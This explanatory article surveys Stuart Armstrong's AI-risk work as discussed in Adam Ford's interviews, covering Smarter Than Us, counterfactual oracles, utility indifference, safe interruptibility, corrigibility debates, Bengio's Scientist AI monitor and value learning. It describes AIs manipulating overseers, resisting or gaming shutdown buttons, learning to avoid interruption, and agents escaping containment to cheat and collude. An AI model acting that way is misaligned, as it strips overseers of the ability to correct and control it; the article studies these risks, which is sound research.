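# Adam Ford's interviews with Stuart Armstrong on AI risk and Smarter Than Us

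## What are the interviews, and what does Smarter Than Us argue?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who works on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Adam Ford, who runs the video series Science, Technology & the Future, has interviewed him several times. Armstrong was first interviewed while at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group that studied threats to humanity as a whole, and later after he had moved to a company, Aligned AI. *Smarter Than Us* (2014), his short book for general readers, is about what happens if machines become more intelligent than people, and why it would be hard to tell such machines what to do.

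Ford's series mixes interviews with talks and panels, some from events in Melbourne. In September 2020, he posted a conversation of more than two hours with the AI researcher Joscha Bach about whether GPT-3, then a new language model, understood anything. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ford filmed in Oxford, noted in Overcoming Bias' *Adam Ford Interview* that Ford already had 506 videos on YouTube, almost all of them with futurists. In Lifeboat Foundation's *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future*, the notice for a talk he gave in 2022, Ford predicts that progress in AI will probably be explosive and will matter more than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though he has also filmed critics.

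Armstrong came to AI from pure mathematics. His Oxford doctorate was in parabolic geometry, according to Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, and he then moved into computational biochemistry, where he designed ways to quickly compare molecules that might serve as medicines. At FHI he worked on formal decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), anthropic probability (how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer), and how to map people's partly defined values onto a machine. More than 100 media articles mentioned his work with the AI company DeepMind on "interruptibility" (roughly, whether people can safely interrupt a learning machine), according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Armstrong*. He later co-founded Aligned AI, which Foresight Institute's *Iterate The Game* describes as a company for solving the alignment problem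 (getting AI to do what people want).

### The recordings

Two talks and two interviews have firm dates of one kind or another:

- December 2012, date of recording: a talk by Armstrong, "Predicting AI… or Failing to", at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford. FHI released the footage, as *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* records, and Ford edited the conference videos.
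- 4 February 2015, date of posting: the first part of a video interview about *Smarter Than Us*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, a think tank, put up Ford's post of it. Neither IEET nor Ford gave a date of recording.
- 23 and 24 April 2022, dates of the event: a talk by Armstrong at Stepping Into the Future, Ford's free online conference.
- 9 November 2022, date in the schedule: an interview with Armstrong, by then at Aligned AI.

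Ford recorded interviews as well as lectures in Oxford in 2012. He interviewed the philosopher Aaron Sloman at St Anne's College, and IEET's *Artificial Intelligence* places that interview at the same conference. Armstrong's item on FHI's list, however, is a lecture. Early copies of the conference videos were dated 2013 in their opening credits, so the same footage may appear under either year. A filmed interview with Armstrong from May 2014 is by the podcaster Nikola Danaylov and is unrelated to Ford's series.

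The 2015 interview has no published transcript. Beside the video, IEET printed the publisher's description of *Smarter Than Us*, a short biography and the opening scene, but none of the conversation. Ford reviewed the book on Goodreads the day the video was posted, calling it a good primer both for newcomers and for people who already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion. The book is the firmest evidence of what Armstrong thought at the time.

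### Where the book came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of very advanced AI, commissioned *Smarter Than Us* and announced it in *New eBook* in February 2014. MIRI put the full text online for free and also sold a pay-what-you-want download, with a suggested price of $2.99, to fund its research. A German reader on Goodreads described the roughly sixty-page book as an entertaining appeal for donations. That is a little unkind, but the book does end by telling readers how to help.

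Few academics worked on the subject then. Armstrong told The Next Web (2014), a few weeks after the book came out, that he thought there were more papers on dung beetles or on Star Trek than on risks to human existence. He was writing for people who knew dangerous machines only from films, which explains much of the book's style.

Armstrong outlines the argument of *Smarter Than Us* in one sentence, which readers picked out for *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. He argues that human-level AI is plausible and could become extremely powerful, that programming it safely means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise falls far short of the task. The first two claims, about AI's power, need different evidence from the last two, about giving it instructions.

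### From smarter to in control

Smarter Than Us opens with a Terminator, the killer robot of the films, shooting its way into a university IT department to destroy one program on a small laptop. The laptop is meant to be the more dangerous of the two. Armstrong suggests that people readily fear the Terminator because it resembles the lions and bears that threatened their ancestors. But he describes the robot as "nothing but an armed and armored bear", and people dealt with bears long ago without becoming stronger than bears.

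He makes the same point with chimpanzees in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, a magazine-style article from August 2014. He calls the human brain "not much bigger" than a chimpanzee's, though it is about three times the size. The difference in results is far larger, since people number several billion and have built industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand. MIRI says that people steer the future because they are the cleverest species, and that they will hand over the steering wheel when they build something cleverer.

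Armstrong uses "cleverer" to mean better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or thinking like a human. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* argues that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person, and that competition between governments and companies will push engineers towards building one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself a mental task, so a machine better than people at all mental tasks could design a better machine still, and so on. An AI much better than any human at nearly all mental tasks is now called a superintelligence.

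Armstrong argues that an AI could come to dominate the world without full superintelligence. Superhuman ability in any one of three areas (social skill, technological development or economic ability) would quite likely let it do so quickly, and he thinks an AI that reached the human level in one would soon pass it. He also describes two ways a capable AI would gain control. First, people who consult an AI that makes better decisions than they do will hand over more and more decisions to it, because checking each one slows them down and their competitors will not wait. Eventually they will be involved in only a few key choices. Second, an AI that can predict its overseers' moves can manipulate them.

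Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the starting point, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reproduces a passage in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell quotes this remark in order to dismiss it. Kelly has a point against the idea of a single scale of intelligence that ranks machines above people. His objection is weaker against Armstrong, who asks only whether a machine is better than people at some particular thing that brings power. A machine that was superhuman at making money would meet that test even if it was poor at poetry.

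A harder objection concerns who would hold the power. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) grants that machines may have enormous speed and originality, but observes that neither requires agency, meaning the capacity to pursue one's own ends. If machines without agency can have these abilities, people can use such machines, and a rebellious AI has no natural advantage over its owners. The chimpanzee comparison fails here because chimpanzees never had obedient humans working for them. Armstrong partly concedes the point when he concludes that the world will come to be dominated "by AIs or AI-empowered humans". Domination by AI-empowered humans would be a very different outcome from domination by AIs, however unpleasant it might be for everyone else. That leaves his argument from delegation, which is that competition will lead people who own powerful tools to let the tools make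 the decisions.

J. Mark Bishop disputes that last step. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he accepts that the wide deployment of autonomous machines is an existential danger, but he denies that AI will make people redundant and expects good results from AI with humans in the loop. He and Armstrong agree about the danger of autonomy but disagree about whether humans will stay in the loop, which depends more on firms, armies and governments than on intelligence. *Smarter Than Us* calls the removal of humans inevitable, but its reasoning supports only an economic tendency in that direction, which rules or a single public disaster can slow.

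Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Armstrong's own Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), also had doubts. In his *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence*, the much longer 2014 book by FHI's director Nick Bostrom, or of related writing, very compelling. He had written separately on the classic arguments for a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming ability. Armstrong's claim that AI would go "soon" from human-level to superhuman skill is a short version of the same idea, and he puts no figure on it. Garfinkel still rated AI safety a high priority, but in FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* he says the arguments need far better analysis before anyone urges people to drop other good work for their sake. In 2024, a Goodreads reader similarly found Armstrong's case intuitively plausible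 but too short to support such bold conclusions.

### Saying what we mean

Powerful machines would not be a problem if they did what people wanted, and the second half of the argument is about why they might not. A computer carries out what its programmers wrote, which is often not what they meant. Armstrong notes that even the best human software has about one error in every ten thousand lines. He blames this on the human brain, which evolved to understand other people. Programming is more like talking to an alien, because a computer doesn't fill in what a speaker leaves out, as a person would.

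Armstrong's example is an order to fetch a person from a burning building. A firefighter would need no further explanation. For a machine that takes the words literally, any outcome with the person outside is a success, even an explosion that throws the body into the street. So the programmer adds that the person must be alive, but then has to define "alive" and "the person", and Armstrong follows these definitions down to limbs and body parts. Each added condition rules out one bad rescue but leaves others open, such as carrying the person out alive but maimed, or carrying them out safely but knocking down the neighbours' house to clear a path. The essay *Value is complex and fragile* uses almost the same case, a wish to save one's mother from a fire, and concludes that nobody can tell beforehand which of their values a given rescue will involve. On that view, the only safe AI would share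 all of a person's standards of judgment.

The difficulty is easier to see with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for an AI to maximize. Designers who want to end cancer might score each outcome as minus the number of people with the disease. A world in which medicine has cut the cases to one thousand scores −1,000, but a world with no people scores 0, so the AI ranks it higher. Smarter Than Us describes an AI like this, which kills people to cure cancer. A Goodreads reader objected in 2014 that working AI researchers would think it had a very poor model of the world. But its model may be perfect. It predicts both worlds correctly and ranks the empty one higher because of the rule its designers wrote.

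According to IEET's summary, *Smarter Than Us* argues that a nearly correct rule may not produce a nearly perfect world. Getting one piece wrong, such as consciousness, may "in some cases" leave about 0% of the value people hoped for, not 99%. The result depends on how the pieces combine. Leaving out one of a hundred equal parts would lose 1% of the value if the parts add, but all of it if they multiply. Consciousness seems to multiply, since art and laughter are worth little in a world where nobody experiences them. The qualification "in some cases" matters because other values, such as a taste for variety in food, look more like items in a sum.

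Readers objected to how literal-minded the machine is in the burning-building example. In 2016, one wrote on the Goodreads page for Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* that the example was like explaining binary arithmetic and voltages to a computer before asking it to add two numbers. The reader argued that neural networks learn what a human being is from examples, just as self-driving cars learn what not to hit. This is a fair objection to the idea that programmers must write every definition by hand, but it does not settle how a machine that recognises a person should weigh that person's legs against the neighbours' house.

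Another reader asked in 2015 why greater intelligence would not solve the problem by itself. The cleverer of two people hired for a job usually understands better what the client wants, and an expensive lawyer earns part of the fee by talking clients out of foolish requests. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Ford discussed it that same month in *Interview about Superintelligence, the Orthogonality Thesis and AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). The lawyer wants to please the client, or at least to be paid, but an AI might work out exactly what its designers meant and still maximise what they wrote. The thesis shows that such a machine is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

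Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that people would find it difficult to give sensible instructions even to a superintelligent AI without this fault. He sets aside whether the AI would want to obey and, for the most part, whether it would take its orders too literally.

Armstrong concludes that an AI in such a powerful position would have to be much more moral than a human being, and that "it seems we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy" before anyone can program a safe one. Philosophers have worked on these questions for more than two thousand years without reaching agreement.

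## Can an AI be safe without first being given the right values?

Even if nobody can yet write down human values for a machine, designers might be able to limit the damage that an AI with the wrong goals could do. Armstrong has worked on two ways to do this. One is to build an AI that only answers questions, and the other is to build one that gains nothing by resisting correction. He was working on both by 2010, and researchers still argue about newer versions of each.

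### An AI that only answers questions

An Oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. A doctor could ask it how to treat a disease, read the answer and then decide whether to use it, so a flaw in the AI's goals could do harm only if a person acted on its answer. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling such an AI and found that even this narrow design is hard to make safe. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

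An Oracle AI's answers influence the people who read them. If it is scored on whether its predictions come true, it can do well either by foreseeing events or by giving answers that change them. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) added that people might become dependent on the machine, though he still judged Oracle AIs "strictly safer" than general ones.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to remove the incentive to influence readers. Their counterfactual oracle is an Oracle AI that is scored only on answers nobody reads. Usually the AI gives its answer, receives a reward of zero, and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Perhaps once in a hundred questions, a random event hides the answer permanently. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome and rewards the AI according to how close its answer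 came. Misleading a reader can't raise the reward, because the reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

The scoring rule also has to favour honest answers when the AI is unsure. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the error. Suppose a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8. An answer of 6 is off by 2 either way, so its penalty is always 4. An answer of 8 has a penalty of either 0 or 16, for an average of 8. The best answer under this rule is always the expected outcome, which for a counterfactual oracle is the outcome expected if nobody reads the answer.

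Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Investors reacted to published forecasts, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 without a published forecast, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the actual profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An ordinary Oracle AI, rewarded for being right after publication, would do better to predict 10.5, since the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would have caused over 40% of the profit.

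The counterfactual oracle therefore gives up some accuracy. In the experiment, its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. This inaccuracy is an advantage when the question is about dangers. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop coming true once someone has read them. For example, a town that asks about floods needs to know what would happen if nobody acted.

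Other limits are harder to accept. The AI can answer only questions that an automatic system can mark later. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must be ready to test the treatment whenever the AI's answer stays hidden. The AI learns only from hidden answers, so people have to give up some answers to make the others worth reading. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first AI might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The scheme assumes that the AI can't tamper with the marking. It also doesn't stop people from becoming dependent on the AI, since they could hand their decisions to an honest forecaster as easily as to a dishonest one.

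### Training an AI to have no preferences

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to get the benefits of an Oracle AI in a different way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on oracles, including the 2012 paper, as attempts to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Bengio and his colleagues instead want to train their "Scientist AI" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Its central component is a Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

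The training data separate facts from people's claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data record only that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. This should teach it to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. The Predictor also learns from a fixed body of data, and the effects of its answers never feed back into training, so the process does not favour an answer because it pleased a reader or brought about some result.

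This approach differs from the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, an AI of unlimited cleverness that maximises its reward, and designed the oracle so that manipulation would bring it no reward. Bengio and colleagues hope never to build such a maximiser. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls their approach "architectural". If an AI's growing ability goes into better explanations and predictions instead of open-ended action, there should be less deception and power-seeking.

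Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in training selects for them, so one would turn up only by accident. The result depends heavily on dangerous Predictors being that rare, which the proof assumes without showing. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing an honest Predictor. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

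The first Scientist AI will probably be used to monitor other AIs. It is meant to estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's favourable November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

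*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a mathematical objection to this use. Its theorems show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. The filter might work if the Scientist AI were as capable as the untrusted AI, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI.

The theorems rule out a perfect filter but not a useful one, and *AI Safety* proposes combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. The reason to use the untrusted AI at all is commercial, since people want software that does things. A Predictor can estimate whether a software patch will cause trouble, but somebody or something else has to write and install it. Be Giant describes the big companies' leading models as trained to act, to persuade and to pursue objectives. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*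 (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had set. Even his own design allows for agents, as long as ordinary, inspectable code supplies the agency and the Predictor checks each action. People will need to be able to stop AI that acts for as long as companies build it.

### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

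Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, introduced the idea and explained why a capable AI would lack this disposition by default. An AI that maximises a utility function will usually get a higher score if it keeps running and keeps that function. It would therefore gain by preventing a correction, even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal.

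Penalties for disobedience seem a poor remedy, because the AI would still gain by finding a form of disobedience that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a design in which the AI never has an incentive to resist.

Armstrong had already suggested a way to make an AI safer without first giving it the right values. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Normally the AI would gain by getting control of the detonator or the guard. But if its utility function gave destruction the same value as success, any effort spent on the detonator would be wasted. Utility indifference means adjusting an AI's utility function so that the AI gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to its goals. The method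 is attractive because designers don't have to understand the utility function, though they do need access to it.

For an AI with a shutdown button, the rule is:

utility if someone presses the button = shutdown utility + (utility expected if nobody presses it − utility expected if someone does)

Suppose the AI expects a value of 10 if people leave it running and 2 if they shut it down. The correction in brackets is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown is now worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as staying on. The table shows that the size of the correction matters.

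| Correction | Nobody presses | Someone presses | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | It gains by keeping people from the button |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | It gains nothing either way |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | It gains by getting someone to press the button |

An AI with the correction of 12 might even do harm on purpose, to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. The correction also has to change with the AI's expectations. If the AI wins a lottery and now expects 50 from carrying on, a correction of 8 is far too small, and the formula has to give 48.

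Soares and colleagues showed that an AI with this rule shuts down when someone presses the button and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working. In their example, an AI writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the AI's expected utility is 10 with software that obeys the shutdown button and 10.01 with slightly simpler software that ignores it. If someone pressed the button with the simpler software installed, the machines would keep going, a disaster with a utility of −1,000. The correction would then grow to 10.01 + 1,000, making the total after a press 10.01 again. The AI chooses the simpler software because the correction cancels out the −1,000 from the disaster.

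They also found a stranger fault. Until someone presses the button, the AI behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. A more dangerous AI without access to its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

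Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the fault with the coin. They were more worried about the neglected button, because compensating the AI for shutdown is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's version avoids that problem but makes the AI act as if it held false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles. No proposal in the paper met all their requirements.

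### Interrupting an AI while it learns

Many AI systems learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, a method called reinforcement learning, rather than starting with a finished utility function that someone can adjust. Each time someone stops them, they may learn from that too. In the 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong studied how to keep such systems from learning to avoid being stopped.

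Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay in and sort boxes, even though its owners care more about the boxes outside.

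Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the AI's behaviour, and want the AI to learn as though it will never be interrupted again. Whether it does depends on its learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of the reward that each action leads to. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, whatever the AI then does. Sarsa uses the action the AI actually takes next, which during an interruption is the one forced on it. Sarsa therefore learns to give lower estimates to the actions that led to the interruption.

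Orseau and Armstrong's paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In one small example, an AI can take a route with a total reward of 2, which passes through a place where people may interrupt it, or stay out of their reach and get 1.8. If they interrupt it at least half the time, the first route yields less than 1.75. A Sarsa agent then learns to avoid the people, while a Q-learning agent still prefers the first route. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action it would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

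The proof requires a finite environment with no dead ends, which the AI must keep exploring. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, although their probability can rise towards certainty later. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, but left open whether it holds for methods that adjust an AI's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers now train language models mostly with such methods, so the theorem offers little direct assurance about these models.

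It also concerns what an AI learns from being interrupted. An AI that has read about off switches could reason about them before anyone presses one. An AI that acts as if it will never be interrupted also won't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every day, which should leave its work in good order beforehand. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

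### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose overriding objective is to help chosen people guide, correct and control them. Such an AI would have a reason to keep its shutdown button working, because its whole purpose would be to keep those people in control. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, also warns in a 2024 overview, *0. CAST*, against making corrigibility one aim among many, because the other aims would give the AI reasons to resist correction.

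In a debate with former MIRI research fellow Jeremy Gillen on the podcast Doom Debates, Harms compared a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss along with any facts the boss may have missed. He doesn't think an off switch alone is enough, because an AI that shuts down on request could still manipulate people. He also isn't reassured that OpenAI can change GPT-5, because he thinks the model is too weak to stop the company.

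Harms thinks the AI should obey and people should "do ethics". Corrigibility seems to him much simpler than human values, which include things like a love of blue skies and lazy afternoons. In his example, a stranger asks Anthropic's model Claude for help setting up a laboratory, supposedly for vaccine research. An AI that must be both helpful and harmless has to weigh helpfulness against possible harm, whereas a corrigible AI would refer the request to Anthropic's staff. This shifts moral responsibility to whoever is in charge, and a corrigible AI controlled by a tyrant would serve the tyrant.

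Gillen agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that Harms's method would reach it. Harms hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers find and fix its remaining faults. Gillen's December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares this approach to designing a cargo ship by testing it on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and poor balance, which the builders can fix, but not how the ship will behave in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, the builders need a theory of storms and wear.

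An AI's safety comes under the greatest strain after it has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Engineers can train away the bad behaviour they see before then, but without a theory of how the AI works, they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught it to pass their tests. Gillen grants that every repair helps a little and that people who look for hidden flaws may overestimate them, but he still considers the approach "near guaranteed to fail". Harms now agrees that the useful feedback would run out early. He has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of corrigibility after finding that it would reward an AI for ruining the world.

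Gillen also doubts that corrigibility has the simple core that Harms sees in it. Harms admits that this is an open question and suggests testing it by asking many people, or many AIs, what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in a given situation and seeing whether they agree. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no experimental work had followed from his proposal.

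Both men would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence with present knowledge. If companies insist on building one, both would rather they aim for corrigibility than for human values. Gillen's reason is that a corrigible AI would give people a chance to correct their other mistakes, whereas an AI that acts on its own idea of what people value has to get that idea right the first time.

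## Can an AI learn what people value?

Few people could write down everything they care about, but their choices reveal some of it. Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of programming it in. If it worked, nobody would have to define "alive" for the machine at the burning building. The AI could learn from watching people, in rescues and other situations, that they want the victim out unharmed and the neighbours' house left standing.

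The standard version of this idea is inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. An AI that finds the reward can do better than the person it watched. An AI that only copies a driver's journey to the airport will repeat her wrong turns, but one that works out where she is going can find a faster route.

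To do that, it has to recognise that the wrong turns were mistakes. Many methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, which even out over many observations. But people also repeat the same mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An AI that allowed only for random slips would conclude that some of these people truly valued the goods more. An AI therefore has to learn what people want and, at the same time, how well they pursue it.

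### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into actions, including all the person's biases:

planner(goal) = behaviour

The AI sees only the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that it knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Whatever goal the AI then considers, some planner would turn that goal into exactly this behaviour. The AI therefore can't work out the person's goal from behaviour alone, just as no one can work out two numbers from their sum.

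In a comment on a post by Armstrong about the result, a reader described going to the kitchen one morning and picking up a knife. The reader could have made a sandwich or done something self-destructive with the knife, and made a sandwich. With some illustrative numbers, at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of sandwich | Value of injury | How the person chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
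| Rational pursuit of a goal | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest value | Sandwich |
| Perfectly irrational pursuit of the opposite goal | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Sandwich |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Makes a sandwich whatever the values are | Sandwich |

An AI that only had to predict the reader's behaviour could use any of the three explanations. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions, where a physicist could use either one in practice. But an AI that acts on someone's behalf needs to know their goal. If it accepted the first explanation, it might pass the bread. If it accepted the second, it would competently pursue the opposite goal. Whatever the AI does, some goal that fits all the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible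 mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It seems the rule should work here too, since the theory that a person wants lunch sounds much simpler than the theory that they want to be hurt but fail at it every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, explaining a person as perfectly irrational is almost as simple as explaining them as rational, because the program needs only two extra minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the way of choosing. The same method works on any explanation, however realistic, so an AI can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its exact opposite.

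The explanation with no goal is simpler still. Any full explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that does only that. The explanation with no goal is that program with a zero added for the goal. Another very short explanation is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, which means nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic account needs far more detail, because it has to state how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine.

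Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but don't prove it. The realistic account could be short if some simple rule connected people's behaviour with their true goals. They doubt such a rule exists because cultures explain the same behaviour differently, people change their minds about which choices are rational, and even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for such a rule without finding one. The proof about opposite goals doesn't depend on this, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

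Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who republished Armstrong's post, cautioned engineers that the proof applies to one theoretical measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods developers use to keep their models simple. But he thought those methods would probably fail too.

The reader with the sandwich was less impressed and argued that one ordinary morning was enough to rule out the absurd explanations, and that a few more obvious tests would rule out most of the others. Armstrong replied that there are many more wrong goals than those in his examples, and that many of them are simpler than the right one. Excluding them all would take about as much information as describing the right goal directly. The reader's tests also depended on already knowing that people prefer lunch to injury, which is the kind of knowledge the AI lacks.

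People do work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can learn these from observation alone because, as David Hume argued, facts about what is never settle what ought to be. The result therefore leaves value learning possible if someone supplies the right assumptions.

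### The assumptions Armstrong adds

Knowing how a person reasons can help reveal what they value. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him and be judging from his manner that he has the better cards. An observer could distinguish these goals by seeing whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of her brain represented what.

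Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from this idea. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI does most of the inferring about what a person prefers, using assumptions that people build in. The most important assumption is that a person's preferences are the mental comparisons they make between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice, since no fact about nature requires anyone to count these comparisons as preferences.

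He also assumes that an AI can find out what a thought refers to by checking which things in the world the thought varies with. The AI would learn about preferences a person isn't thinking about by working out how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create preferences instead of revealing them. Armstrong and Mindermann had already described this problem in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from the sales that they really like the product.

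The last group of assumptions is about combining the preferences into one utility function. Each preference counts according to its strength, and preferences about very strange situations count for less. People's wishes about their own wishes, such as wanting to be more generous, can raise or lower the weight of the others. Preferences that depend on mistaken beliefs don't count. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect to be happy and respected, and they are wrong about that, the AI should help them find happiness and respect and steer them away from the date.

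Armstrong gave the plan a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the method on an imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and he suspected there was a cleaner way to combine them. One early reader asked how an AI could extend a preference for happy experiences to every possible physical system when nobody knows which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

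*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection to the single utility function. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may have no common measure. Armstrong partly agrees. He later said that most people have no defined answer to how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but he thought this hardly mattered, since almost any answer they might settle on would lead to a world with both art and living people. His reasoning is less reassuring for questions where people's answers would lead to very different worlds.

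### Extending a concept to new cases

Armstrong next turned to the strange situations that his agenda had mostly given less weight. In February 2022, he and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford to work on what the EA Forum post *Aligned AI* calls "value extrapolation". Its central idea is concept extrapolation, or extending a concept or goal learned in familiar cases to new ones in a way its designers would endorse. Ford's page for Armstrong's talk that April includes the claim that solving concept extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient" for AI alignment.

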